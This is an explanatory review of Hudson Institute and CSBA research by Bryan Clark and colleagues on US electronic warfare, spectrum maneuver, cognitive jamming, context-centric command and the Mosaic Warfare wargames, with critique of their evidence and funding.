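# The Hudson Institute on Electronic Warfare, the Electromagnetic Spectrum and Autonomous Operations

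## What problem does Bryan Clark say the US military has in the electromagnetic spectrum?

The electromagnetic spectrum is the range of radio, infrared and visible energy that radars, radios, satellite navigation and cameras use. Armed forces rely on it for most of their sensing and nearly all their long-distance communication. Electronic warfare is the fight over its use, and it has three parts. Electronic attack means jamming or deceiving the other side's receivers, for example by burying a radio signal in noise or feeding a radar false echoes. Electronic support means listening, to learn which transmitters are active and where they are. Electronic protection means keeping one's own equipment working under attack, for example by hopping between frequencies faster than a jammer can follow.

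Drones, radars and guided weapons all depend on the electromagnetic spectrum. The pilot of a small drone usually steers it over one radio link, watches its camera picture over another, and relies on satellite navigation to know where it is. Satellite signals are so faint when they arrive that even a modest transmitter on the ground can swamp them. A radar must transmit pulses to detect objects from their echoes. Guided weapons steer by satellite navigation, a radar or infrared seeker in the nose, or corrections sent over a radio link, and an opponent can interfere with each of these. The US military uses the term "electromagnetic spectrum operations" for electronic warfare together with the communications and sensing that share the spectrum.

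### Clark and his co-authors

Bryan Clark has argued since the mid-2010s that the United States is losing this contest. According to the Hudson Institute's page *Bryan Clark*, he served in the Navy as an enlisted submariner and then an officer, led studies on the Navy's headquarters staff, and became special assistant to the chief of naval operations, the service's top officer. From 2013 to 2019 he worked at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank, where he led studies for several Pentagon offices. He now directs the Center for Defense Concepts and Technology at the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank.

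Three co-authors recur. Timothy Walton, who writes on Chinese military doctrine, worked with Clark at CSBA and then at Hudson. Whitney McNamara was a senior analyst at CSBA with earlier posts in the State Department and the Pentagon. Dan Patt is a senior fellow in Clark's center at Hudson. The main works run as follows:

- 2017: Clark and Gunzinger (2017), in *Winning the Airwaves*, revised a 2015 study that urged US forces to transmit less and at lower power.
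- 2019: Clark, McNamara and Walton (2019), in *Winning the Invisible War*, compared how the US, Chinese and Russian militaries plan to fight in the spectrum.
- 2020: Clark, Patt and Harrison Schramm, in *Mosaic Warfare*, took up artificial intelligence and autonomous systems as aids to faster decisions.
- 2021: Clark, Walton and colleagues, in *The Invisible Battlefield*, turned the comparison into a list of technologies to fund.
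- 2025 and 2026: Clark's later Hudson reports moved on to deterrence, and to whether jamming and deception can make an opponent doubt its sensors.

### An assessment that Congress ordered

Clark and Gunzinger were already making this complaint in 2017. They wrote that the Pentagon, with no rival of its own size after the Cold War, failed to develop a new generation of spectrum equipment. China and Russia used the pause to field systems aimed at the sensor and communication networks that US forces had come to depend on. Clark and Gunzinger judged that the old American advantage "may in fact no longer exist."

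In the defense authorization act for 2019, Congress told the Pentagon to arrange for an outside group to assess its electronic warfare plans. Clark and colleagues gave a fuller diagnosis in the resulting report to Congress, then published a version of it as *Winning the Invisible War*.

They were concerned about how the Pentagon spent its electronic warfare money, not about a shortage of it. The proposed budget for fiscal 2020 included $10.1 billion for electronic warfare, about as much as for the F-35 fighter or the Ford-class aircraft carriers. Research funding was up 9.7 percent on the year before and procurement 7.1 percent. But the research money for fielding networked and self-adapting equipment would shrink for several years after 2020. Procurement would keep rising through 2024, but mainly for a few programs tied to particular aircraft and ships, such as the Next Generation Jammer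 and the improvement program for the SLQ-32, a shipboard system. These programs update equipment that the services already have. In their view, the Pentagon's 2017 electronic warfare strategy gave no better direction, because it covered organization, training, equipment and partnerships but left out how US forces would fight in the spectrum.

The way the Pentagon decides what to buy is part of the explanation. Under its formal requirements process, planners picture a future war, list what US forces would have to do in it, and note where they would fall short. Each of these gaps can then justify a program. The newest equipment, known as cognitive electronic warfare, uses machine learning to recognise unfamiliar signals and choose a response. Because it is designed for signals that nobody has catalogued, it fills no gap on the list and has trouble becoming a program.

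Clark and colleagues also object more broadly that a gap depends on guesses about the enemy's tactics and about how US forces will want to fight years from now. In 2021 they added that the scenario, the opponent's equipment and the behavior of allies must all turn out roughly as forecast. As an illustration, if a requirement rests on five independent assumptions, each with an 80 percent chance of being right, all five hold only about a third of the time.

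Gap planning also tends to produce a "laundry list" of fixes, each matching some Chinese or Russian system, so the opponent in effect sets the agenda. Completing the list could take the Pentagon a decade or more, while China and Russia move on to other systems. The budget would not cover the list anyway, since the authors expected electronic warfare spending to be flat or lower after 2020. They would still keep gap planning for aircraft carriers, strategic bombers and nuclear submarines, whose jobs are easier to predict.

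Congress had asked for recommendations on closing gaps, among other things, and had named Iran alongside China and Russia. The authors considered a full list of gaps outside the study's scope and doubted that one would help. They treated Iran and North Korea as lesser versions of the same problem, reasoning that both get their technology and tactics from China or Russia.

The study is a net assessment, a method Andrew Marshall pioneered at the National Security Council before running the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment for more than forty years. Net assessments have no fixed procedure. This one describes each military's doctrine, then the trends in its equipment and organization, and then identifies asymmetries, which are lasting differences that give one side a threat to worry about or an opening to use. It sorts these into disadvantages to live with, disadvantages to reduce, disadvantages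 the US might reverse, and strengths the US was neglecting. The best asymmetries to exploit are those an opponent would find slow or expensive to change, such as geography, alliances, culture or the design of its forces. The study openly accepts that this approach leaves some known threats unanswered.

### The home team can stay quiet

The 2019 study describes ten asymmetries, and geography matters most. A war over Taiwan or the Baltic states would take place close to China or Russia. Their forces can put sensors on their own soil and connect them by cable, which a distant jammer cannot disrupt. They can build antenna arrays too large for any ship, and they have years to learn what the local radio environment normally looks like. McNamara and Clark (2020), in a short article also titled *Winning the Invisible War*, call this the "home team" advantage and rank it as the most important asymmetry.

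US forces arrive by sea and air with only the equipment that fits on board. They have to coordinate by radio, and they often depend on monostatic radar, which has its transmitter and receiver in the same place, for warning and defense. An enemy listening for radar signals can detect each pulse.

Other things being equal, a listener can detect a radar from much farther away than the radar can detect the listener. A radar pulse spreads out on the way to its target, and the echo spreads out again on the way back, so the power that returns falls off as $1/R^4$, where $R$ is the distance. The listener picks up the pulse after a single trip, so the power it receives falls off only as $1/R^2$. Doubling the distance cuts the echo to a sixteenth of its power but the listener's signal only to a quarter. Two listening stations can then locate the radar by each taking a bearing and finding where the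 lines cross.

Clark and colleagues do not think the Pentagon can do much about the cause, since it cannot change Taiwan's location or persuade China or Russia to stop giving priority to their own regions. It could make its forces transmit less, which is why Clark and colleagues propose silent sensing and jamming from expendable drones. Allies also give US forces nearby places to operate from, although the bases in Japan, South Korea and Guam are all within reach of China's long-range weapons. China would lose some of its advantage if it fought far from home, because it would need expeditionary forces of its own and would face some of the same handicaps.

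### Plans made in advance

The second asymmetry is in command, and the argument mostly concerns China. Chinese planners have a good idea of where a war would happen, which of their units would fight and what the Americans would probably bring. Their concept of System Destruction Warfare uses that knowledge. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) groups its equipment, units and people into systems for particular functions, such as gathering information or delivering fire. Commanders settle plans by consensus before an operation starts, with branches for foreseeable events, and the force then carries them out. The aim is more to paralyze an opponent than to destroy it piece by piece, so American communication links are priority targets for jamming and deception.

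Clark and colleagues see a weakness in all this preparation. If a US force turns up in an unexpected combination, or changes its behavior halfway through, Chinese staffs have to replan and their commanders have to agree again. Clark and colleagues suspect that AI will deepen the problem, because they think PLA leaders probably want it to help senior commanders write better plans for people and machines to execute, which would centralize decisions further.

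American doctrine, by contrast, calls for what the US military calls mission command, in which a junior leader who loses contact with headquarters acts on his or her own judgment of what the commander wanted. But the authors say junior commanders have neither the staff nor the software to plan anything new, so they fall back on habit and on doctrine, which the enemy can also read. Mission command therefore does not yet give the US the advantage it should in theory have over a rigid opponent, though it might with better planning tools and an arrangement that puts each commander in charge of whichever units he or she can still reach. In 2019 the authors cautioned that "one approach is not necessarily better than the other."

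This description fits Russia less well. Russia tries to maintain a fixed electronic warfare network near the Baltic states, but its officers have more freedom to improvise than Chinese officers, and they have used that freedom in Syria and Ukraine.

### Many specialised systems against a few flexible ones

China and Russia field many kinds of jammers and receivers, mostly for use against particular kinds of equipment. Most of the newer Russian ground systems, for example, do one job in a narrow band of frequencies. This gives both countries a lot of capacity. According to Clark and colleagues in 2021, China and Russia have electronic warfare teams in individual ground companies, aviation squadrons and ships, while US forces generally keep theirs at higher levels of command.

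The United States has fewer types of electronic warfare system than China and Russia, and each covers a wider range of threats. Clark and colleagues suggest that having fewer types to update may make it easier to introduce new technology, and that China's and Russia's many types could become hard to coordinate and maintain.

That guess is reasonable, but a year later McNamara and Clark made nearly the opposite point about ships, aircraft and troop formations. They wrote that multimission platforms are so complicated that their hardware and software are difficult to change, which slows American innovation. Both claims can be true if a flexible jammer is easy to update and the warship carrying it is not. But American jammers are mostly carried on expensive ships and aircraft, so the advantage could easily disappear before it reaches the fleet. The 2019 study rates American electronic warfare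 technology as arguably the best of the three, but American forces as generally the slowest to modernize.

### Argued, not measured

Net assessments often test their comparisons in scenarios, using wargames or tabletop exercises, partly to learn how each side's leaders see the balance. Clark and colleagues did not have time for this and left it for later work. This is a weakness because their strategy targets Chinese commanders' confidence that a plan will work. They do not estimate how long a PLA staff needs to change a plan, or how much disruption an unpredictable US force would cause.

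Some of the asymmetries are better supported than others. The home-team advantage follows from geography and physics, so a wargame is very unlikely to overturn it. The claim that Chinese forces are rigid is much weaker. It relies heavily on Western readings of Chinese doctrine, particularly a 2018 RAND Corporation study by Jeff Engstrom, and doctrine is a poor guide to what officers do once a plan has failed. Some of Hudson's own evidence also counts against it. PLA units regularly jam communications, radars and satellite navigation in their exercises, which may well teach them to adapt when they are jammed, and the Chinese military experiments with electronic warfare more often than the American one does.

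The argument also has a consistency problem. The authors fault gap planning for depending on forecasts of enemy behavior, but they rely heavily on one large forecast themselves, that the PLA will stay inflexible until the US has built a force that can exploit that inflexibility. They might be right, because military cultures change slowly. But by their own account American procurement is slow too, and the study doesn't establish which would change first.

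### Who paid for the research

The Pentagon paid for the 2019 study through a contract with its Defense Technical Information Center, so CSBA was assessing the department that was paying it. Even so, the study's criticism of the department's spending does not seem softened. CSBA's other funders include foundations, corporations and government agencies. While at CSBA, Clark led studies for the Office of Net Assessment, whose method the 2019 study uses.

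Hudson's funding mix is different. Hudson Institute's *2024 Annual Report* lists total revenue of $32.9 million, with 44 percent from investment activity, 24 percent from individuals, 17 percent from foundations, 15 percent from corporations and about 1 percent from government. Leaving out investments, corporations supplied roughly a quarter of the rest. Government money has been larger in other years. Hudson's audited accounts for 2022 list $1.67 million in federal grants and contracts. Hudson accepts money from democratic allies of the United States but refuses it from nondemocratic governments.

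Boeing, General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman each gave $50,000 or more to Hudson in 2024. Palantir, a software and AI company, and Epirus, which makes high-power microwave weapons, each gave between $20,000 and $49,999. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, joined Hudson's board that year. Clark was among the center directors who briefed the institute's supporters. The big manufacturers earn much of their money from the large multimission platforms that Clark wants to replace in part, but Palantir and Epirus sell the kinds of planning software and microwave weapons that he wants the Pentagon to buy. Hudson publishes donation totals only for the whole institute, not for Clark's center.

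## How would US forces maneuver in the spectrum, and has the Pentagon taken up the idea?

Clark and his co-authors want US forces to fight by spectrum maneuver, which means gaining an advantage by changing where, when, on what frequency and from which unit a force transmits or listens, instead of building equipment powerful enough to overcome the enemy's. In a House Armed Services Committee hearing transcript, *Department of Defense Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2021), William Conley, a former Pentagon director of electronic warfare, says that anyone who turns the dial on a radio is maneuvering in the spectrum.

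The Pentagon began to adopt this approach once before. According to Clark and Gunzinger, half to three quarters of the aircraft in an American strike package late in the Vietnam War were there to suppress air defenses. Losses reached 2 percent per strike, enough to destroy about a quarter of a force's strike aircraft over 15 missions. Stealth aircraft with passive sensors and low-power radios offered an alternative to building ever stronger jammers. After the Cold War, the Pentagon stopped at 21 B-2 stealth bombers and three stealth destroyers and went back to upgrading its powerful radars and jammers. Clark and Gunzinger wanted to revive the earlier effort under the name "low-to-no power" warfare.

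### Superiority in one place, for a while

In 2019 Clark and colleagues asked the Pentagon to treat the spectrum as a domain of war, like the sea or the air. They defined superiority in the spectrum as the ability to operate there and deny it to the enemy in a chosen area for a chosen time.

The Hudson researchers want planners to think about radars the way navies think about submarines. Navies don't worry much about whether a warship can sink a submarine in a duel, because separate sonar arrays and torpedoes dropped from aircraft do much of that job. Suppose China fields a new air-defense radar that American jamming aircraft cannot blind from a distance. Gap planning calls for a better jammer. But a planner who only needs the radar to fail during one raid has other choices. The attacking aircraft can stop transmitting, small disposable jammers can fly close to the radar, and the aircraft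 can release long-range weapons before they come within its range.

Writing again in 2020, Clark and colleagues complained that the Pentagon treats the spectrum as a utility, with jamming, listening and communicating as separate activities. Considering them together matters more than the formal label and, according to the 2019 study, should help even if official doctrine never adopts the change.

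### Listening by default

In contested areas, US forces would rely almost entirely on passive and multistatic sensing. A passive sensor finds a target from energy the target emits or reflects, without transmitting. Multistatic radar puts the transmitter and the receivers in different places, so the receivers don't transmit. The transmitter might be an expendable drone or somebody else's mobile phone tower.

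*Passive Coherent Location Radar* (Mathis 2020) describes radars that track targets using reflections of ordinary radio and television broadcasts, so the target gets no warning. Mathis presents them as an emerging threat to US forces, which is a reason for caution about how much the technique favors the United States. Clark and Gunzinger themselves note that such methods need detailed models of local signals and weather, which are hard for a visiting force to build.

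The case for silence rests on a listener's advantage over a radar. A radar's signal weakens with the square of distance on its way to a listener, but the echo that the radar needs weakens with the fourth power. If a radar can just detect an aircraft at 100 kilometers, detecting the same aircraft at 200 kilometers through added power alone takes 16 times as much, which lets an enemy pick up the radar from four times as far away as before.

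The listener's margin is also very large to begin with. USAFA ECE's *The Radar Range Equation*, a course reading from the US Air Force Academy, describes a one-megawatt radar whose antenna concentrates its power 1,000-fold. It can detect a target with a radar cross section (a measure of how strongly an object reflects) of one square meter at about 472 kilometers. From the same equations, the power that a receiver on the target collects, divided by the power of the echo that the radar collects, is

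$$\frac{P_{\text{listener}}}{P_{\text{echo}}} = \frac{4\pi R^2 G_l}{G_r\,\sigma}$$

where $R$ is the distance, $\sigma$ the radar cross section, and $G_l$ and $G_r$ the gains of the listener's and the radar's antennas. With the simplest possible listening antenna ($G_l = 1$), the ratio at 472 kilometers is about 2.8 billion. It's no surprise, then, that Lee (1991), in *Interception of LPI Radar Signals*, found that fairly modest receivers could easily detect most radars of the time, which sent short pulses at high power.

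Low-probability-of-intercept radar narrows this disadvantage by using a coded signal that the listener doesn't know. The radar spreads its energy over a longer time and a wider band, then compares the returning echo with the code. To the listener, the signal looks much like background noise. Suppose a radar makes each pulse 1,000 times longer and cuts its peak power to a thousandth. Each pulse carries the same energy, so in principle the radar's range is unchanged. But a receiver that responds only to peak power now detects the radar at about one thirty-second of the old distance, because signal strength falls with the square of distance and the square root of 1,000 is about 32. The listener can recover some of this loss with a receiver that adds up the signal over longer periods.

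Clark and colleagues also propose using silent sensors to find a target's direction or rough distance, so that the radar can then send a narrow beam at the lowest power needed. Detecting a target at half the radar's maximum range would take a sixteenth of full power.

The authors accepted in 2019 that missile defense would still need active radar. In 2021 Clark and colleagues asked for passive and multistatic sensors that can track missiles, including hypersonic ones, but they doubted that a force far from home could keep enough of these sensors in position. They therefore also called for conventional single-site radar, redesigned to be harder to locate.

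That concession is sensible but big. Ships and air bases are obvious targets for Chinese missiles, and their defenses would be transmitting just when hiding matters most. Cueing helps only if the silent sensors are in place, which the authors doubt. In their favor, a ship that switches on its radar once missiles are on the way reveals little the attacker did not already know, though it may help the attacker aim the next salvo. On balance, their answer reduces the problem but does not remove it. When a congressman asked Clark in 2021 where the United States was most vulnerable, he told the House Armed Services Committee that it was the reliance on active sensors and high-power radio networks, and gave missile defense as an example.

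### Jamming from close in

Most American jamming today protects the ship or aircraft that carries the jammer, or another that it escorts, so a strong transmitter sits on or near something the enemy wants to hit. Clark and colleagues propose moving jammers and decoys onto cheap, expendable craft. A jamming signal travels only one way, so a drone 10 kilometers from a radar needs a hundredth of the power that an aircraft would need at 100 kilometers. Several small jammers can also time their transmissions so their signals add up.

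Rick Larsen, whose congressional district includes a base for the Navy's Growler jamming aircraft, asked Clark at the hearing how to balance spending between such platforms and newer equipment. Clark replied that the Growler would become a "quarterback" that stays back and directs expendable drones flying closer to the target. Some of the money would have to move from the aircraft to the drones.

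Every radar, radio, jammer and decoy would also contain listening equipment. A radio that can detect a jammer can switch to a clear frequency, point its beam away from likely enemy receivers and lower its power to what the intended recipient needs. Hudson's analysts expect this to add little cost, since most modern antenna arrays can already transmit and receive.

So many transmitters in one area would interfere with one another. A jammer can drown out friendly passive sensors, for example, or a radar can illuminate friendly ships. Electromagnetic battle management is the software that coordinates a force's jamming, sensing and communications to prevent this. The authors want it to run on each piece of equipment, where it could use signals from the local receiver and exchange fewer messages with the rest of the force.

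All of this depends on radio links, which China plans to jam. Clark and colleagues raise this objection themselves and answer that a commander would control only the units still in contact, an arrangement they call context-centric command. They add that if each piece of equipment can do several jobs, a shrinking network will keep some ability to do each job.

This works better for jamming than for sensing. A drone that has lost contact can go on jamming a radar. A passive receiver that has lost contact will often have only one bearing on its target. It needs a second to fix the target's position, and being able to do other jobs does not provide one. An enemy can also detect the drones' data links. Clark and Gunzinger propose links that are hard to intercept, which may be good enough between neighboring drones, but Chinese sensors on shore can avoid the problem by using cable.

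### Dislocation and disruption

The 2019 study names two effects that maneuver should have on an opponent, both taken from Robert Leonhard's book *The Art of Maneuver*. Dislocation prevents the opponent from reaching its objectives, or from reaching them on time. Disruption damages the opposing force directly so that its parts no longer work together.

In the study's example of dislocation, enemy ships and aircraft have gone silent to avoid detection. US drones search for them by looking for broadcast signals that bounce off them. Other expendable drones send out radar pulses, and receivers deployed from an uncrewed ship pick up the echoes. Missiles home in on any enemy that uses an ordinary radio. The US force stays hard to find and uses jamming and directed-energy weapons (lasers and high-power microwaves) to stop more of the incoming missiles. The opponent might miss its timetable even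 if it keeps most of its fleet.

The disruption example is more aggressive. A large uncrewed submarine releases small drones that provoke air defenses into switching on. Expendable craft locate the missile batteries and direct microwave weapons onto them to damage their electronics. A crewed submarine uses a microwave weapon against the power supply of an over-the-horizon radar, while stealth aircraft strike a command center.

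The Hudson Institute does not say how many drones either operation would take, or how many would survive long enough to be useful. The disruption example also carries a political risk that dislocation mostly avoids. Over-the-horizon radars usually sit well inside the country they protect, so attacking one would probably mean attacking Chinese or Russian territory.

### Choosing equipment for adaptability

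*The Invisible Battlefield* also proposes a way to choose equipment, called decision-centric planning, which values adaptability over predicted performance against a particular threat in a particular scenario. Planners would keep their options open for as long as possible. During an operation, this would give a commander more choices and the enemy more possibilities to worry about. Over several years, it would let engineers counter a new Chinese jammer, or get ahead of it, without waiting for a new ship or aircraft.

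Militaries have adapted quickly in the spectrum before. Conley told the House committee that when Allied aircraft hunted German submarines in the Bay of Biscay during the Second World War, each side typically answered the other's new radar or radar-warning receiver within four months. Clark (2021), in *Regaining EMS Superiority Through New Technologies*, his written testimony for the same hearing, doubts that today's forces could repeat this. Adding a sensor or jammer to a modern American ship or aircraft can take years of software work and structural changes, on top of the time needed to build the device.

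Adaptability isn't enough by itself. AI controls could make a powerful search radar highly adaptable, and Chinese listening posts would still find it. The study therefore uses net assessment to pick technologies, and sorts them into four groups by purpose:

- **Avoid contests the US is unlikely to win.** Adaptive equipment would make American networks less predictable, so that the Pentagon need not answer each Chinese system with one of its own.
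- **Undermine Chinese and Russian advantages.** This group includes passive and multistatic sensing, networked receivers and jammers, radar that is hard to intercept, and equipment that can both listen and jam.
- **Turn difficulties into opportunities.** Wideband equipment would react to new signals during a mission, software would reprogram older equipment automatically, and planning aids would help junior commanders who lose contact with headquarters.
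- **Build on American strengths.** The study lists simulated training, battle-management software, and open standards that let engineers swap parts and connect networks.

Simulation matters because Chinese and Russian satellites can watch open-air training ranges, which discourages US units from practicing their best techniques there.

The weak point of decision-centric planning is that adaptability is hard to measure. Engineers can test whether a radar detects a given missile at a given distance, but they have no comparable test for adaptability, and a program office could claim that almost any system is adaptable. An official who can afford only one of two jammers would need some way to score their adaptability.

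### A third strategy in seven years

The Pentagon published its Electromagnetic Spectrum Superiority Strategy in October 2020. Clark's testimony lists its five goals: superior equipment, an agile and integrated infrastructure, readiness across the whole force, partnerships with allies and industry, and effective governance. He welcomed its central idea that US forces should maneuver in the spectrum to avoid threats, exploit opportunities and share frequencies with civilians. How much of this came from his work is unclear, because the Navy already had a concept called Electromagnetic Maneuver Warfare by 2017 and others in the Pentagon had similar ideas.

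The Pentagon has struggled to carry out its spectrum strategies. Joseph Kirschbaum of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, told the March 2021 hearing that the department had not fully implemented its 2013 or 2017 strategy. It had failed to write detailed implementation plans, put people with enough authority in charge, or set up a way to check progress, though he did not think the strategies themselves were bad. Each time, the department wrote another strategy instead. His team also reviewed 43 studies and found remarkable agreement about the problems, including outdated equipment, slow acquisition and too little realistic training.

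Larsen pointed out that a working group had reached much the same conclusions in 2006, and asked why the next 15 years would be any different. Kirschbaum hoped greater attention would help, but he explained that the armed services sign off on these strategies and then spend according to their own priorities.

Clark instead wanted Congress to concentrate on technology and operating concepts, because it had already changed the governance of spectrum policy several times with little result. He said that about 40 percent of the Pentagon's procurement and research money for electronic warfare went to roughly ten programs, each tied to a particular platform and mostly continuing Cold War methods. The technologies he preferred were all getting some support, but most received only enough to sustain them.

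Clark and the GAO agree more than this suggests. Clark complained in his testimony that none of the bodies responsible for spectrum policy can direct spending. That is a governance problem, and spending is unlikely to change until somebody has the power to direct it. He suggested that a body such as the Joint Requirements Oversight Council should manage the new strategy's implementation. The council had the necessary authority, but it was an odd choice because it also oversaw the requirements process that Clark blames for gap planning.

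Battle-management software was further along, but the services were developing it separately. By 2021 the Army had a planning tool for electronic warfare, and the Navy had a different system for managing its use of the spectrum in real time. Clark and colleagues had identified incompatible data standards and differing security levels as the main obstacles to connecting such systems. One partial remedy is STITCHES, a Pentagon research program that automatically writes the software needed to link two networks. At the hearing the subcommittee's chairman, James Langevin, asked who was responsible for ensuring the services' systems could connect. Kirschbaum answered "Everyone," and added that the job tended to come second, third or fourth in priority.

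In June 2022, the Hudson Institute was still criticizing the Pentagon for being slow to implement the 2020 strategy, and said that investment in electronic warfare was not rising relative to the Chinese and Russian threat. It made these criticisms when announcing a discussion that Clark would host with Pentagon officials. Hudson has an obvious interest in that judgment, but the judgment fits the pattern the GAO had described. Both assessments are too old to show how far the software, governance or funding had come by 2026.

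### Sharing frequencies with 5G

Mobile phone companies want many of the frequencies the military uses, and the Federal Communications Commission had been giving commercial users a larger share. In written answers after the hearing, Kirschbaum said the military would prefer unrestricted access to bands that civilian industry considers vital. He gave the example of millimeter wave, very high frequencies that the military regards as crucial for operations and the phone industry needs for 5G.

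Clark urged Congress not to resist commercial use of the spectrum, and he wanted the Pentagon to buy equipment that can share it. He reasoned that a radio or radar that can change frequency to escape jamming can also do so to make room for a phone network. Kirschbaum also saw promise in sharing frequencies dynamically, partly because reserving bands for the military may not be practical overseas.

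This argument suits the force Clark wants better than the one the US had. In 2017 he and Gunzinger wrote that American sensors and radios were largely hard-wired to their frequencies, would be very expensive to modify, and lacked the agility to share spectrum with commercial systems. If regulators reassign bands faster than the Pentagon replaces that equipment, US forces will lose access to those bands before they have new equipment to compensate.

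Clark also warned that more agile equipment might not work with the older systems that allied forces use, and that sharing the technology with them could create security risks. One workaround is to give each ally its own zone for sensing or jamming. He thought this could work across the wide distances of the western Pacific but might be impossible in Eastern Europe, where forces would be closer together and events would move faster. He thought the most promising option was for allies to adopt American battle-management tools and exchange plans shortly before acting on them.

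## What are AI and uncrewed systems meant to do when their links are jammed?

Clark and his co-authors expect China and Russia to cut many of the radio links that connect a spread-out force, and they want machines to make up for part of the loss in three ways. Software inside a radar, radio or jammer would choose signals faster than an operator can. Planning software would help a junior commander who has lost contact with headquarters. An uncrewed vehicle would continue its task after losing its control link or satellite navigation, an ability known as jamming-resistant autonomy.

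### Choosing a signal in seconds

Most electronic warfare equipment works from a library of known signals. Engineers record an enemy radar's signals, work out how to jam them, and load the method into the equipment before a mission. If the radar then switches to a signal outside the library, the operator may have to wait for an update. To avoid that delay, Clark wants cognitive equipment that devises its own response, and automatic updates for older equipment.

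*FTCN Replay* (2026), the trade journal JED's March summary of a podcast interview, gives Karen Haigh's requirements for a "cognitive" system. Haigh, who wrote the book *Cognitive Electronic Warfare*, says it must predict activity in the spectrum, make decisions toward a goal, and learn from the results of its own actions, all at the pace of the mission and with little supervision. A cognitive jammer might send a radar false echoes, detect that the radar is still tracking the aircraft, switch to noise, and record which technique worked.

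The machine would choose the frequency, signal shape, power and timing, while a person would choose what to protect or attack and which frequencies to leave alone. In 2019 Clark and colleagues wrote that operators must let the equipment make some decisions if it is to work at machine speed. In Shephard Media's *Fast decisions from cognitive electronic warfare technology may be crucial to spectrum*, Haigh says speed matters because an unfamiliar transmitter can be lethal in less than a minute. She thinks many people are too quick to rule out machine decisions in the field, and she counts the Kalman filter, a common algorithm for estimating things like a target's position, as machine learning. But engineers can check a Kalman filter's equations in advance, whereas a jammer that learns during a mission may do something they never checked.

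By 2019, adaptive algorithms that react to an enemy's actions were already reaching equipment in the operating forces. But in March 2026 Haigh warned that the US was still slow to adopt equipment that is cognitive in her stricter sense, and she blamed acquisition rules, contracting and divisions between the services more than the science. The US has largely failed to adopt even CESMO, a NATO standard for sharing observations of the spectrum in real time, and many American specialists don't know it exists. She thinks computing power is a smaller obstacle than many people assume, because engineers can shrink a model to fit the device.

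By contrast, the Australian Army Research Centre's *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence RASAI Capability* calls adaptation during contact with the enemy "unrealistic with current technology" and favors modifying machines quickly after each experience. That paper is about robots in army formations, which probably explains much of the disagreement. A ground robot gets slower and less certain feedback than a jammer, which has a limited set of choices and can often detect within seconds whether a radar has lost its target.

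### Command follows the radio

A military headquarters normally decides who commands whom, then tries to build a network that supports the arrangement. Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020), in *Mosaic Warfare*, reverse the order. Under context-centric command, a commander controls the units that he or she can still reach. If jamming splits the force, each part gets its own commander, who plans as follows:

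1. The commander writes a task order that gives the job, place, timing, priority and acceptable risk, and estimates the enemy's strength.
2. Software lists the units in contact, keeping the number manageable, and the commander chooses which to make available.
3. Each unit "bids" for the task according to its location, equipment and condition, much as a ride-hailing app matches drivers with passengers.
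4. The software combines the units into one or more plans and predicts how each would turn out.
5. The commander approves a plan, or changes the task order and runs the software again.

When separated groups cannot communicate, the software Clark and colleagues propose would use sensors and predictions to keep them from getting in each other's way. A person would decide the aim and accept the risk, and the software would work out which units and tactics to use. It would not set its own tasks and approve its own plans.

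Context-centric command works best with a disaggregated force, which uses many smaller, simpler units that can combine in different ways instead of a few multimission platforms. For example, one frigate and several uncrewed vessels might replace a group of three destroyers. The proposal would keep most of the traditional fleet, partly because small craft lack endurance and need larger ships to carry and supply them.

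Suppose a force has two sensors, two jammers and two shooters, and an attack needs one of each. The commander has $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ combinations. If enemy jamming isolates one sensor, four combinations remain. If it isolates one unit of each type, one remains, and if it isolates both sensors, none remain. A destroyer that carries its own sensor, jammer and missiles offers only one combination, but it needs no radio link to use it.

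Splitting the force can also leave a commander without a type of unit the mission needs. Suppose commander A can reach one sensor, one jammer and both shooters, while commander B can reach only the other sensor and jammer. A can still form two combinations of sensor, jammer and shooter. B can watch and jam but cannot attack, however good the planning software is. A larger force makes this less likely, although a jammer that covers a wide area can isolate many neighboring units at once.

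US Army exercises suggest that partial loss of contact is the right case to plan for. According to Breaking Defense's *'California jammin'* (2026), officers in the unit that plays the enemy say they rarely manage to cut off all communications. Battalion headquarters are getting a satellite radio that is particularly hard to jam, and smaller units can move down a list of backup systems. The greater weakness, according to the article, is how people cope once they leave their main network. That fits the case for planning aids better than the case for fully independent machines.

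### Three wargames set in 2035

CSBA tested these ideas in three wargames. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had come up with the Mosaic Warfare concept, paid for the study. Patt had been deputy director of DARPA's Strategic Technology Office, which published the concept in 2017, and was running a robotics and AI company when the study came out.

In each game, a "Traditional" team used the forces the Pentagon planned to have and ordinary staff planning. A "Mosaic" team used disaggregated units and a simplified version of the planning software. CSBA gave the two forces about equal overall capability. It hypothetically funded the Mosaic units by shifting roughly $100 billion of the $2.3 trillion in procurement expected through 2035. The scenarios were an evacuation from the Democratic Republic of Congo, a regional power's attack on American allies, and a campaign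 against enemy missiles and sensors in Tanzania and Kenya.

The African missile campaign was the hardest of the three. Both teams planned simultaneous attacks across the western Indian Ocean, but only the Mosaic team achieved its objectives, and it did so after two of the three phases. It lost more units than the Traditional team, but most were small or uncrewed, and its lost platforms cost less than a third as much. The Traditional team suffered heavy early losses, switched to attacking one area at a time, and was still trying to degrade the missile launchers at the end. Mosaic players also planned faster, because the software gave them plans they considered "85 percent solutions", which they only had to adjust.

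These results are encouraging, but the games could not show that the concept would work in a war. The organizers scripted the enemy's actions instead of using a live opposing team, so they could not test whether a more complicated American force would confuse an opponent. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the Mosaic team had more people, which may have helped it run more operations at once.

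One of the measures almost automatically favors Mosaic, because dividing a force into more pieces raises its score whether or not an enemy would notice the difference. CSBA scored the complexity of each force by taking the natural logarithm of the number of ways its sensors, command posts and weapons could combine. Going from two units of each type to four raises the number of combinations from 8 to 64 and the score from about 2.1 to 4.2.

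The evidence on trust is also weak. Clark and colleagues report that players quickly accepted the software's plans, including some unconventional ones, and tended to do so without much analysis. But a player who rejected a plan could not write a different one and had to change the task order and try again. The software could not simulate operations in any detail, and players often relied on the single score it gave each plan. They may have accepted the plans because they trusted the software or because they had too little information to object.

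The organizers included enemy jamming in the games, but they assumed that at least one unit in each Mosaic force could periodically hear from its commander and report back. They also assumed that all units could exchange data and that engineers had solved the main problems in logistics, machine control and autonomy. The games therefore did not test a force that had no communications at all, which is their most important limitation as evidence about jamming.

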